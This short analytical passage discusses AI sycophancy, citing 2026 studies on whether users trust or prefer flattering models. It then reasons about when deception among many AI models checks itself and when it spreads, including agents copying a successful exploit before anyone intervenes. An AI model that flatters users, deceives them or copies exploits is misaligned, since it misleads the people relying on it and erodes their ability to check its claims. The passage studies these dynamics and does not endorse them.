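Real users may not notice that they are being misled. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people trusted sycophantic models, which agree too readily with their users, more than other models and rated them as less biased. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants did not prefer a more sycophantic version to the ordinary one. Such preferences may limit how much a successful model flatters, but this limit need not become stricter as flattering models spread, because it comes from users' taste.

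Deception among many AI models is therefore most likely to limit itself when the people it harms soon find out and can easily check a model's claims or switch models, and when deceptive models then lose out to honest ones. It can keep spreading when it harms someone other than the person choosing the model, or when other agents see an exploit succeed and copy it before anyone intervenes.
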